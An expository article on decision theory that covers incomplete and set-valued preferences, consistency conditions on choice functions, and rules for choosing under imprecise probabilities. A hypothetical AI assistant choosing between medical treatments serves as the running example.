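# Coherence of Imprecise and Set-Valued Preferences in AI Decision-Making

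## Preferences, choice sets and what coherence means

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually assumes that rational agents have none. Its standard model gives an agent one utility function, which is a numerical scale of value, and one probability for each event, so the agent can compare any two options. Since the 1960s, economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out which parts of the theory hold without this assumption. The agents they describe have several utility functions or probability distributions, and may find more than one option acceptable without ranking those options as equal. The subject is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on comparisons between pairs of outputs. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) note in *A tutorial on learning from preferences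 and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the statistical models behind this practice resemble those that researchers use to learn a person's preferences between foods or room temperatures.

### Two treatments

Suppose an AI assistant must recommend one of two treatments. Treatment A adds 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, and treatment B adds 15 years at 90 percent. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use these figures to illustrate a choice where a person might have no clear preference. A patient, or an assistant acting for one, need not rank the treatments by multiplying years by quality, which gives 14 for A and 13.5 for B.

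Four relations are possible between A and B. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B.

- The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Strict preference for B is the reverse.
- The agent is indifferent (A ~ B) if both hold. The two are then exactly equal, and any improvement to one makes it preferred.
- A and B are incomparable if neither holds.

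Preferences are complete if every pair of options is comparable. They are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C.

Indifference and incomparability look alike from the outside because the assistant favours neither treatment in both cases. The small improvement test separates them. Adding one year to treatment A gives A+, which is 21 years at 70 percent quality, and the assistant prefers A+ to A. If it had ranked A and B as exactly equal, transitivity would commit it to preferring A+ to B as well. If it still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal, and since it preferred neither, they were incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of this argument in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

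A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Had the assistant preferred A+ to B, A and B might have been equal, or they might have been so slightly incomparable that one extra year was enough to make A+ preferable.

Karni and Vierø build the test into their definitions. They start from strict preference alone and count an agent as indifferent between two options only when exactly the same alternatives are strictly preferred to each. The assistant prefers A+ to A but not to B, so it is not indifferent between A and B. Many textbooks instead call an agent indifferent whenever it has no strict preference either way, which is harmless if the agent can rank all the options. Under that definition, the assistant is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, yet prefers A+ to A, so it seems to violate transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories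 of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the case counts against completeness or against transitivity depending on how one defines the relation.

### Whether incomparability is real

The test concerns the assistant's attitudes. Whether the treatments themselves lack a ranking is a further question, and philosophers disagree about it.

In Joseph Raz's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Those who take such cases at face value often add that the options serve different values with no common measure. This supports their view less than it may seem to, because different values can still be comparable in some overall respect.

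Others think the ranking of the two careers only seems incomplete because the chooser cannot tell what it is. On their view, either one career is better or the two are equal. An agent that accepts this can assign probabilities to these possibilities and maximise expected value, which gives it a complete ranking to act on.

A third group blames vagueness. "Better than", like "bald", may have borderline cases, where it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the test cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability. This seems right, because a small improvement to a borderline case usually leaves a borderline case. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness rules incomparability out, but his argument rests on a principle about comparatives to which critics have found many counterexamples. Dorr,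 Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue from language instead. They hold that all comparative expressions follow the same rule, so if two things can be compared at all, one is at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments in that paper that assume anything good is better than anything not good.

Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she calls them "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, so if one small step never makes comparable things incomparable, he is comparable with Michelangelo too. For an agent that has to choose, parity works much like incomparability,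 because a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice and either option may be permissible.

The formal theory applies whether or not any treatments are truly incomparable. Even if every pair has a true ranking, an agent may not have found it. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) gives more ordinary sources of incompleteness: an observer may have only partial information about someone's preferences, the person may have limited powers of discrimination, or the "agent" may be several people who disagree. Whether the treatments are truly incomparable does matter for what the assistant should do next, because learning more about them could resolve ignorance about which is better but not true incomparability.

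### Sets of utilities and sets of probabilities

Two utility functions represent the assistant's preferences. The first, u₁, multiplies years by quality. The second, u₂, multiplies years by the square of quality, which gives discomfort more weight.

| Treatment | Years | Quality | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70% | 14.00 | 9.80 |
| A+ | 21 | 70% | 14.70 | 10.29 |
| B | 15 | 90% | 13.50 | 12.15 |

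The assistant prefers one treatment to another only if every utility in the set ranks it higher. Both utilities rank A+ above A. They differ on how A compares with B, and they still differ when A+ replaces A. The small improvement test detects this pattern.

At 70 percent quality, the two utilities disagree about whether a treatment is better than B only if it lasts between about 19.3 and 24.8 years. A shorter treatment is worse than B on both utilities, and a longer one is better on both. Karni and Vierø measure incompleteness in much this way, by the width of the range of sure payments that an agent cannot rank against a given gamble. Here the range is about five and a half years wide. A tester who began by adding five years to treatment A would have seen a clear preference and missed the incomparability.

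Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard utility theory that does not assume any two alternatives are comparable. Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects every preference the agent has. The sum u₁ + u₂ is such a function. It assigns 23.80 to A, 24.99 to A+ and 25.65 to B, so it correctly ranks A+ above A. But it also ranks B above both, although the assistant does not prefer B to either. Someone given only the sum could not tell which of these rankings reflects a real preference.

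A set of utilities keeps that information. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked with lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Writing E_p(u) for the expected utility of lottery p under u, they sought a set U such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

In a 2002 draft, Dubra and colleagues prove that, given a mild technical restriction on the space of outcomes, a reflexive and transitive preference has such a representation exactly when it satisfies independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Continuity requires that preferences still hold in the limit when lotteries converge. Because the representation uses a weak inequality, a tie on one utility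 does not block a strict preference, provided another utility ranks the option higher. Dubra and colleagues also show how far preferences determine the set of utilities. Adding a weighted average of u₁ and u₂ to the assistant's set changes none of its pairwise preferences, so the set cannot be uniquely identified from them.

Imprecise beliefs can also make options incomparable. Suppose the evidence puts a new drug's chance of success somewhere between 40 and 70 percent, while an old drug works half the time, and the assistant cares only about success. It represents its belief by the set of all probabilities in that range, and prefers a drug only if its expected utility is higher under every one of them. The old drug has higher expected utility at 40 percent and the new one does at 70 percent, so the two are incomparable. They remain so if the old drug's success rate rises to 51 percent. Karni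 and Vierø prove that for preferences of this kind, the range of known odds an agent cannot rank against a bet on an event is as wide as its range of probabilities for that event, whatever the stakes. In this example, both ranges are 30 percentage points wide.

Beliefs and values can both be imprecise. Nau distinguishes separate sets of probabilities and utilities, combined in every possible way, from a set of particular probability and utility pairs. Suppose the assistant defers to two physicians. One thinks the new drug works 40 percent of the time and cares most about comfort, while the other thinks it works 70 percent of the time and cares most about length of life. A set of pairs contains only those two outlooks. Separate sets would add two views that neither physician holds, those of a pessimist who cares most about length of life and an optimist who cares most about comfort.

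### What an agent prefers, may pick, picks and reports

A menu is the set of options on offer in one decision. A choice function C gives the options the agent finds acceptable from each menu, and there is always at least one. The assistant rejects A from the menu {A, A+, B} because A+ is better on both utilities, so C({A, A+, B}) = {A+, B}. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that a choice of two options can be read in two ways. The traditional reading is that the agent is indifferent between them. The more general reading is that nothing on the menu beats either option, and the two may be incomparable.

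The assistant still has to recommend something. It may recommend B on one occasion and A+ on the next, and both recommendations fit its preferences. An observer who sees only the recommendation of B and concludes that the assistant prefers B to A+ is wrong, because its preferences permit either. What the assistant reports is even less direct evidence of its preferences than what it recommends. It might say "B" because the question accepted only "A+" or "B" as an answer, so it could not reply that both are acceptable.

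Experiments show that the preferences people report can depend heavily on the question they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48 percent chose the complete clean-up. The researchers asked another 170 people to supply a missing figure that would make two programmes equally attractive, and inferred from each answer which original programme the person favoured. Only 12 percent favoured the complete clean-up.

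Cailloux and Destercke require a preference to stay stable when irrelevant features of the question change. By that standard, many people have no preference between the two programmes. Random error explains the shift in answers poorly, because the shift goes in a direction the researchers predicted. But people may still have a complete ranking, with one of the two procedures biasing their answers. In both cases, we cannot simply assume that either percentage is the share of people who prefer a clean beach. Some psychologists keep the assumption of completeness by studying choices under a single procedure, though the ranking they find may hold only for that procedure.

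### Three senses of coherence

Writers on decision theory use "coherent" for at least three properties, and an agent can have one without another. A further option, treatment M, shows the difference. It is a compromise that adds 17 years at 80 percent quality, scoring 13.60 on u₁ and 10.88 on u₂.

*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, defines coherence as representability. A choice function is coherent if some non-empty set of probability and utility pairs generates it, with an option acceptable exactly when it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one pair. "Coherent" without qualification is best kept for this sense. On the menu {A, M, B}, treatment A is best under u₁ and B is best under u₂. M is not best under either utility or any weighted average of the two, so a coherent assistant with these utilities accepts A and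 B and rejects M. The standard does not test whether the utilities are good, so an assistant that always preferred the shorter and more painful life could still meet it.

Menu-consistency concerns how choices from different menus fit together. One common condition, contraction, requires that an option acceptable in a menu stay acceptable in any smaller menu that contains it. An assistant that accepts B from {A, M, B} but rejects it from {A, B} breaks this condition. Another assistant might reject a treatment only when a single alternative beats it on both utilities. It accepts M, because A is worse than M on u₂ and B is worse than M on u₁. This assistant never breaks contraction, since removing options from a menu cannot add an alternative that beats a treatment, but with these utilities its choices are still not representable.

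The remaining sense, immunity to sure loss, goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. An agent fails it by accepting an option when another would leave it better off by at least some fixed margin in every state of the world. Seidenfeld and colleagues connect this to representability through a theorem that David Pearce published in 1984. With finitely many options and states and one fixed utility function, if an option is not best under any probability, some random mixture of the options on the menu beats it in this way. A similar result holds for M when the disagreement is about utilities. Tossing a fair coin between A and B has an expected value of 13.75 on u₁ and about 10.98 on u₂, more than M offers on either. If the assistant cannot randomise, no available option beats M on both utilities, and rejecting M requires a reason other than loss.

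An assistant can avoid such losses in each single decision and still incur them over time. If it swaps A+ for B, and later B for A, its preferences allow both swaps, but it ends with a worse treatment than it started with. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump.

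## When pairwise comparisons determine choices from larger sets

Each swap in a money pump is a choice between two options, and researchers often test preferences two options at a time. An assistant advising a patient may have to consider five or ten treatments at once. Its pairwise choices determine which treatments it will accept from the full list only if its choices from different sets of options satisfy certain consistency conditions.

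### From pairs to longer menus

A choice function specifies which options the assistant accepts from menus of every size, including each pair. If the assistant accepts only A+ from the menu {A, A+}, it strictly prefers A+ to A. If it accepts both options from {A, B}, it has no strict preference between them.

The natural rule for working back from these pairwise verdicts to larger menus is to accept an option unless another option on the menu beats it in a pair. For the menu {A, A+, B}, this rule gives A+ and B, which are the options the assistant actually accepts.

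The rule does not work for every agent. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, it rejects all three options, but a choice function always accepts something. An agent may also treat a menu of three as unrelated to the pairs within it, since the definition of a choice function does not forbid this. Two conditions rule out both problems:

- **Contraction** (Sen's alpha, or Chernoff's condition): as before, an acceptable option stays acceptable when the menu shrinks around it. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, then C(T) ∩ S ⊆ C(S).
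- **Expansion** (Sen's gamma): an option acceptable in each of two menus is acceptable in their union. In symbols, C(S) ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S ∪ T).

Contraction and expansion together ensure that an option is acceptable in a menu exactly when no other option on the menu beats it. Suppose x is acceptable in some menu. By contraction, x is also acceptable in every pair it forms with another option on that menu, so none of them beats it. Conversely, suppose nothing on the menu beats x. Then x is acceptable in {x, y} and in {x, z}, so by expansion it is acceptable in {x, y, z}. Repeating this step for the remaining options shows that x is acceptable in the whole menu.

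In 1971, the economist Amartya Sen published the general result that a single relation explains an agent's choices from every menu exactly when those choices satisfy both conditions. Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, adds that if any relation explains the choices, the relation defined by the agent's choices from pairs does too.

The pairwise preference relation must have no cycles of strict preference, but it can be incomplete and need not be transitive. For example, an agent might prefer x to y and y to z, yet accept either x or z when offered only those two. If it accepts only x from {x, y, z}, its choices satisfy contraction and expansion, and its choices from pairs still determine its choice from all three.

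In standard theory, an agent has a complete and transitive ranking, so its choices also satisfy Sen's **beta**. Under beta, if two options are both acceptable in a menu, then in any larger menu that contains it, either both are acceptable or neither is. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, x and y are in C(S), and x is in C(T), then y is in C(T). Contraction and beta both hold exactly when a complete and transitive ranking explains the choices from every menu. Economists usually combine the two conditions into one, the weak axiom of revealed preference, and Schenone (2023) calls its equivalence with such a ranking a foundational result of economic theory.

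The assistant violates beta. It accepts both A and B from {A, B}, but when A+ is added to the menu, it still accepts B and no longer accepts A. This is the small improvement test applied to menus. An evaluator who used beta to test consistency would fail the assistant just because its preferences are incomplete, even though its choices here satisfy contraction and expansion.

### Choosing by a set of orderings

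Coherent agents need not satisfy expansion. Leaving out the numbers, each probability and utility pair in such an agent's set supplies an ordering of the options, and the agent accepts whatever tops some ordering. Choices of this kind satisfy contraction, because an option that tops an ordering of a large menu still tops it when the menu shrinks. They also satisfy a condition named after the Soviet theorist Mark Aizerman:

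- **Aizerman's condition**: removing options that the agent rejects does not make another rejected option acceptable. In symbols, if C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T, then C(S) ⊆ C(T).

To see why, suppose option x tops one of the orderings on the smaller menu S, and let y top the same ordering on the full menu T. Then y is acceptable on T, so it was not removed and is still on S. Since x tops the ordering on S, it ranks at least as high as y, so x also tops the ordering on T and is acceptable there.

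Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski proved the converse in 1981, showing that some set of orderings generates any choices that satisfy contraction and Aizerman's condition. This direction is harder to prove, but Lahiri's *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* gives a simpler proof by induction. Many later writers cite the theorem from Moulin's *Choice functions over a finite set* (1985), a summary which states that none of its main results is original.

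Together, the two conditions are equivalent to path independence, a property due to Charles Plott: C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)). An assistant whose choices are path independent can divide forty treatments into batches, shortlist the acceptable ones from each, and choose from the combined shortlists. It will end up with the same options however it divides them.

For these agents, choices from pairs may not determine choices from larger menus. For example, an agent might have two orderings, one ranking the options x, z, y from best to worst and the other ranking them y, z, x.

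| Menu | Top of x, z, y | Top of y, z, x | Acceptable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | y | x, y |
| {x, z} | x | z | x, z |
| {y, z} | z | y | y, z |
| {x, y, z} | x | y | x, y |

Option z is acceptable in both of its pairs but unacceptable in the triple, so expansion fails. The treatments A, M and B have this structure, with M as z, because the first utility ranks them A, M, B and the second ranks them B, M, A. An agent that rejects an option only when a single alternative beats it in both rankings would give the same answers on all three pairs but would also accept z from the triple. An agent indifferent between all three options would do the same.

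Benavoli and Azzimonti describe accepting the top of each ordering as requiring less rationality than the rule that accepts z, because it satisfies fewer conditions. Counting conditions seems a poor way to judge which rule is more rational. The agent has good reason to reject z from the triple because z is second-best on both orderings. That reason doesn't apply to the pairs. With y gone, for example, z is the best option left on the second ordering. De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability*, interpret rejection in this way, as a judgment that at least one other option on the menu is better, though the agent need not know which. Seidenfeld and colleagues find the same difference between pairs and triples when the disagreement is between probabilities.

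Whether z is unacceptable in the triple depends on which orderings the agent has ruled out. Stewart follows the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that an agent with conflicting values may regard several ways of trading them off as permissible. Suppose one of these compromises ranks the options z, x, y. Adding that ordering to the agent's set makes z acceptable in the triple but leaves every pairwise answer the same. An observer who has only the pairwise answers therefore cannot tell whether the agent has considered such a compromise and rejected it.

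If an agent accepts both options from every pair in {x, y, z}, there are seven non-empty sets it might accept from the triple, and contraction allows all seven. Aizerman's condition excludes the three sets with a single member. If the agent accepted only x, then removing the rejected option z would make y acceptable, which the condition forbids. That leaves four possibilities for an agent with a set of orderings, and expansion would leave only one, accepting all three options. Stewart also studies agents whose individual values each give an acyclic relation, which may be incomplete or intransitive, instead of a full ordering. These agents might accept just one option from the triple. They still satisfy a weaker form of expansion, under which x is acceptable in the union of two menus if it is the only acceptable option in one and acceptable in the other.

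The table summarizes the results so far. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite Moulin's summary for the third row, where the agent rejects an option only if some alternative beats it on every ordering in a set.

| Conditions the choices satisfy | What explains every menu | Pairs determine larger menus? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction and beta | One complete and transitive ranking | Yes |
| Contraction and expansion | One relation without cycles | Yes |
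| Contraction, expansion and Aizerman's condition | One transitive strict preference, possibly incomplete | Yes |
| Contraction and Aizerman's condition | A set of orderings | Not always |

### What pairs leave untested

Another agent accepts only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z} and only x from {x, z}, but accepts only y when offered all three options. Its pairwise choices rank x over y over z. They are complete and transitive, and they pass any test that uses only pairs.

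This violates contraction, since y is acceptable in the triple but not in {x, y}. No set of orderings can produce these choices either, because any ordering that ranks y first in the triple also ranks y above x. Pairwise testing cannot detect the agent's incoherence, because the only evidence of it is the choice from the triple.

A pairwise test could easily favour this agent over the coherent one with two orderings, because the incoherent agent gives a definite answer to every question while the coherent agent accepts both options each time. If forced to name one option, the coherent agent might choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Its preferences permit each of those choices, although together they form a cycle.

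If we assume contraction, the second agent's pairwise choices leave x as the only possible choice from the triple. This prediction is wrong because the agent violates contraction. For the first agent, contraction gives no prediction about the triple, so any prediction has to come from expansion or from knowledge of the agent's orderings. Someone who extrapolates from pairs therefore relies mainly on contraction when the agent has clear preferences, and mainly on expansion when it has few.

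The number of menus that pairwise comparisons leave untested grows quickly with the number of options. Five options form 10 pairs and 16 larger menus, while ten options form 45 pairs and 968 larger menus. An agent could follow its pairwise ranking on all but one of the larger menus, so no number of pairwise questions can establish that contraction holds.

Comparisons between sets of options could replace menus. In *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), a relation ranks whole sets of options, and the agent accepts the best subset of each menu. This covers every agent that chooses by a set of orderings, because contraction and Aizerman's condition together imply that removing rejected options leaves the accepted set unchanged. However, it doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed, since five options form 31 non-empty sets and therefore 465 pairs of sets.

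### Separating indifference from indecision

Even if an observer sees which options an agent accepts from every menu, and contraction and expansion both hold, the observer still has to interpret the cases where the agent accepts two options. Stewart points out that replacing any incomplete relation with a complete one that treats every unranked pair as a tie leaves the choices unchanged. For the assistant, the replacement is not transitive, since it ties B with both A and A+.

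In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) use this failure to distinguish indecision from indifference. They call an agent indecisive between options that its preferences do not compare, and they argue that an observer can often identify indecision from choices alone. They start from a weaker version of the weak axiom. The original requires an agent to accept x from a menu if it accepts *some* option y there and has accepted x from another menu that also contained y. Eliaz and Ok's version applies only if the agent has accepted x in the presence of *each* option that it accepts from the menu.

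The difference matters for the menu {A, A+, B}, from which the assistant accepts A+ and B. Because the assistant accepts A from {A, B}, the original axiom requires it to accept A from the triple too, so it violates that axiom. The weaker axiom would require this only if A were also acceptable in some menu containing A+. A is never acceptable when A+ is available, so the assistant satisfies the weaker axiom.

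Eliaz and Ok then need a definition of indifference that does not assume completeness. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate it. As in Karni and Vierø's definition, the agent must treat the two options alike in comparison with every third option:

x ≻ z if and only if y ≻ z, and z ≻ x if and only if z ≻ y, for every z.

Two options are incomparable if neither is preferred to the other but some third option compares differently with each, as A+ does when it is preferred to A but not to B. The third option need not be an improved version of either, so this test is more general than the small improvement test. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, states the distinction between indifference and indecision in terms of menus. An agent that is indifferent between two options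 accepts both or neither whenever both are available. An indecisive agent accepts the first and rejects the second from one menu, but accepts the second from another menu that also contains the first.

To use this method, the observer has to know every option the agent finds acceptable, which a single choice does not show. The menus must also include options that could distinguish the two treatments. Without A+ or another option that beats only one of them, A and B would have looked indifferent.

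Observing repeated choices can partly make up for seeing only one pick at a time. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat an option as acceptable if the agent ever picks it from the menu. They describe an agent that picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always picks y over z. If it were indifferent between x and y, it would have to prefer x to z, and if it were indifferent between x and z, it would have to prefer y to x. The even splits rule out both preferences, so x is incomparable with both y and z. The inference is weaker when the frequencies are lopsided. If an agent picks x over y 99 times in 100, Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that the agent prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. An agent that finds two options acceptable may also happen to pick the same one every time, in which case the other would wrongly be classed as unacceptable.

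This method needs only pairwise choices if the agent accepts whatever options a single transitive preference leaves unbeaten, and that preference fits Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition of indifference. They show that the acceptable options in each pair then determine the whole preference. A coherent agent may not meet these conditions. An agent with the orderings x, z, y and y, z, x has no strict preference in any pair, so the pairwise version of the test finds no separating option and classifies all three as indifferent. But when choosing from all three, the agent accepts x and rejects z, so it is not indifferent between them. That choice also violates Eliaz and Ok's axiom, since z is acceptable when paired with x and when paired with y. Transitivity may fail too. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports departures from both completeness and transitivity in the same experimental data, and notes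 that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows for both.

Gerasimou's deeper objection is that the distinction "is not robust". For any agent that the method finds indifferent between two options, an agent with the same strict preferences but indecisive between those options would make exactly the same choices. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) reaches the related conclusion that requiring preferences to fit Eliaz and Ok's definition adds no restriction on the choices they can explain.

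This objection applies only to the method's findings of indifference. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a third option cannot separate A from B when the two are exactly equal, so a finding of indecision stands. A finding of indifference means only that no available option separated them. With three options, the method can never find both indifference and indecision in the same agent. Suppose someone ranks x and y equally and cannot compare either with z. Because this person has no strict preferences, no option can separate z from the others, and the method counts all three as indifferent. Gerasimou's enumeration shows that the problem shrinks as options are added. With four options, 54 of the 85 incomplete preferences that include some indifference fit the definition, and with seven options 83 percent do.

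Letting the agent decline to choose gives a firmer test of whether it is indifferent or indecisive. In another model that Gerasimou considers, an agent chooses only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. The model drops the assumption that every menu has an acceptable option. An indifferent agent will choose from {x, y} and an indecisive one will not, so their behavior differs even without a third option.

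Gerasimou tested both models in a laboratory experiment and analysed the choices of 273 people. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards. Participants saw 50 of the 63 possible non-empty menus, all those with two, three or four options, and could select as many options as they liked from each. About half could also defer. At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu and received £2.40 in cash, or £1.20 if they switched to an option they had not selected earlier. Someone who had deferred received £2.10. Anyone who had selected the whole menu received a random item from it, which gave people a reason not to select options they liked less.

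Gerasimou compared each person's selections with those that three models predicted, counting a partly correct selection as a partial error. For 56 percent of participants, one of the models came within 10 percent of a perfect fit. Utility maximisation was the best fit for 34 percent of participants, and the two models with incomplete preferences were the best fit for another 22 percent. Nearly two thirds of this 22 percent appeared to be indifferent between some options and indecisive between others. The study shows that researchers can collect the data the method needs, at least with six options and volunteers who are patient. The finding of indifference is less certain. Gerasimou's own objection applies to people who fit the model without deferral. The payments also let an indifferent person select just one of two equally good options, which would look like a strict preference.

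### When the menu carries information

All of these conditions assume that an option stays the same when the menu around it changes. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a well-known counterexample in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The switch violates contraction but is sensible, because the longer menu suggests a better kitchen, which is less likely to ruin a steak.

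Manners can have the same effect. A guest may want as much cake as possible but think it rude to take the largest slice. Offered two slices, the guest always takes the smaller one, choosing small over medium and medium over large. Offered all three, the guest takes the medium slice. These choices match those of the incoherent agent that ranked x over y over z and chose y from the triple, but the guest's reasoning is sound.

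Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from problems of this kind that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". On Sen's view, we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. This applies to every consistency condition, including the contraction condition that bears Sen's own label.

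One reply is to describe the options more finely. "The medium slice when a larger one is available" and "the medium slice when it is the largest" could count as different options, in which case the guest never reverses a choice. Hudík argues in *When x Becomes xү* that choosing x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} conflicts with maximisation only if x and y are the same options in both menus. Hudík adds that choice theorists have no systematic account of when they are, and have relied on intuition. But if every change of menu created new options, no two menus would share an option, and nobody could violate contraction.

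Sen's argument seems right about what choices can prove on their own, but it does not make the conditions useless, because explanations based on information or norms can be tested. If the diner switched because the longer menu showed that the kitchen was good, then a diner who already knew this should choose steak from the short menu too. The guest with good manners should take the second-largest slice from a plate of four. When an AI system changes its choice after an option is added, we can ask for the same kind of explanation and test it in the same way. Suppose an assistant recommends surgery over medication, but medication over surgery once a third treatment is available. The explanation would have to identify what the third treatment revealed about the other two, or what norm its presence made relevant.

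## Three ways to choose with a set of probabilities

The consistency conditions don't determine which options an agent should accept. If it has one probability for each event, it can accept whatever has the highest expected utility. With a set of probabilities, each option has a range of expected utilities. These ranges often overlap, so the agent needs another rule. Decision theorists have mainly debated Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility. All three amount to maximising expected utility when the set contains a single probability, but otherwise they can lead to different choices.

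### One menu under each rule

Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the rules on a menu of three options. Option f yields 1 unit of utility in state 2 and none in state 1, option g does the reverse, and option h yields 0.4 in both states. Based on its evidence, the agent can only place p, the probability of state 2, between 0.25 and 0.75. For a medical assistant, the states might be two strains of an infection. Drug f would cure only the second strain, drug g would cure only the first, and drug h would cure either strain 40 percent of the time.

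| Option | Expected utility | At p = 0.25 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | p | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| g | 1 − p | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under **Gamma-maximin**, the agent finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and accepts the option with the highest such value. The lowest values are 0.25 for f, 0.25 for g and 0.4 for h, so it accepts only h.

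Under **maximality**, the agent compares options two at a time and rejects an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Option f is better than h only when p is above 0.4, g is better than h only when p is below 0.6, and f is better than g only when p is above 0.5. No option is better than another across the whole range, so the agent accepts all three.

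Under **E-admissibility**, the agent accepts any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Option g is best when p is 0.5 or less, and f is best when p is 0.5 or more. Option h is never best, and it is the worst of the three when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent therefore accepts f and g. With a fixed utility function, coherence means choosing in this way.

Seidenfeld (2015), in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory*, describes h as "never Bayes but never beaten", where "Bayes" means best under some probability. Maximality permits h and E-admissibility rules it out because the two rules put "some" and "every" in a different order. Maximality requires that for every rival there is some probability at which the option does at least as well. E-admissibility requires some probability at which the option does at least as well as every rival. Option h passes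 the maximality test because it does at least as well as f at p = 0.3 and at least as well as g at p = 0.7, but there is no value of p at which it does at least as well as both.

When there is only one rival, the two requirements are the same, so maximality and E-admissibility agree on every pair.

| Menu | Gamma-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f, g} | f, g | f, g | f, g |
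| {f, h} | h | f, h | f, h |
| {g, h} | h | g, h | g, h |
| {f, g, h} | h | f, g, h | f, g |

Pairwise questions therefore cannot show which of these two rules an agent follows. They can identify an agent that uses Gamma-maximin, because it accepts only h from {f, h} and from {g, h}. Such an agent gives each option a single number, so its ranking is complete and transitive, and its choices satisfy contraction and beta on every menu. It is still not coherent with these utilities, because h is not the best of the three options under any probability, even one outside the set.

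### Adding a coin toss

Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin and take f on heads and g on tails. This mixed option, m, has an expected utility of 0.5 in each state, which is 0.1 more than h. A mix using a biased coin also beats h in both states if it gives f more than 40 but less than 60 percent of the time.

Once m is on the menu, maximality rejects h too, and both rules accept f, g and m. An agent using Gamma-maximin switches from h to m. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley that maximality and E-admissibility always accept the same options if the menu includes every mixture of its options and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains its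 boundary.

The disagreement over h therefore arises when the agent cannot randomise, or when nobody counts randomising as an option.

### What choices reveal about the set

An agent that defers to two experts who disagree might think that p is either 0.25 or 0.75. Another agent might allow every value from 0.25 to 0.75. Both agents make the same pairwise comparisons, because the difference in expected utility between two options is linear in p. If one option has higher expected utility at both 0.25 and 0.75, it also does at every value in between.

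The two agents choose differently from a menu of f, g and a sure payment of 0.5. The agent with two probabilities rejects the sure payment, because g is best at p = 0.25 and f is best at p = 0.75, each with an expected utility of 0.75. The agent with the whole interval accepts all three options, because they tie at p = 0.5.

This difference does not depend on an exact tie. If the sure payment is 0.6, it is best whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent with the interval accepts it, but the agent with two probabilities still rejects it. The original payment of 0.4 would not have shown this difference, because both agents reject it from the triple.

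Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, for every probability, some menu can test whether an agent's set contains it. To test for p = 0.25, we can offer a sure payment of 0.25, a bet that pays 1 in state 2, and a bet that pays one third in state 1. At p = 0.25, all three have an expected utility of 0.25. Any other probability makes one of the states more likely, so the bet on that state has a higher expected utility than the sure payment. An agent using E-admissibility therefore accepts the sure payment only if 0.25 is in its set. With more than two states, the menu needs one bet for each state.

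Two agents with different sets of probabilities must therefore choose differently from at least one finite menu. They differ on the menu for any probability that belongs to only one of the sets. But their pairwise preferences can still be identical, as they are for the agent with two probabilities and the agent with the interval.

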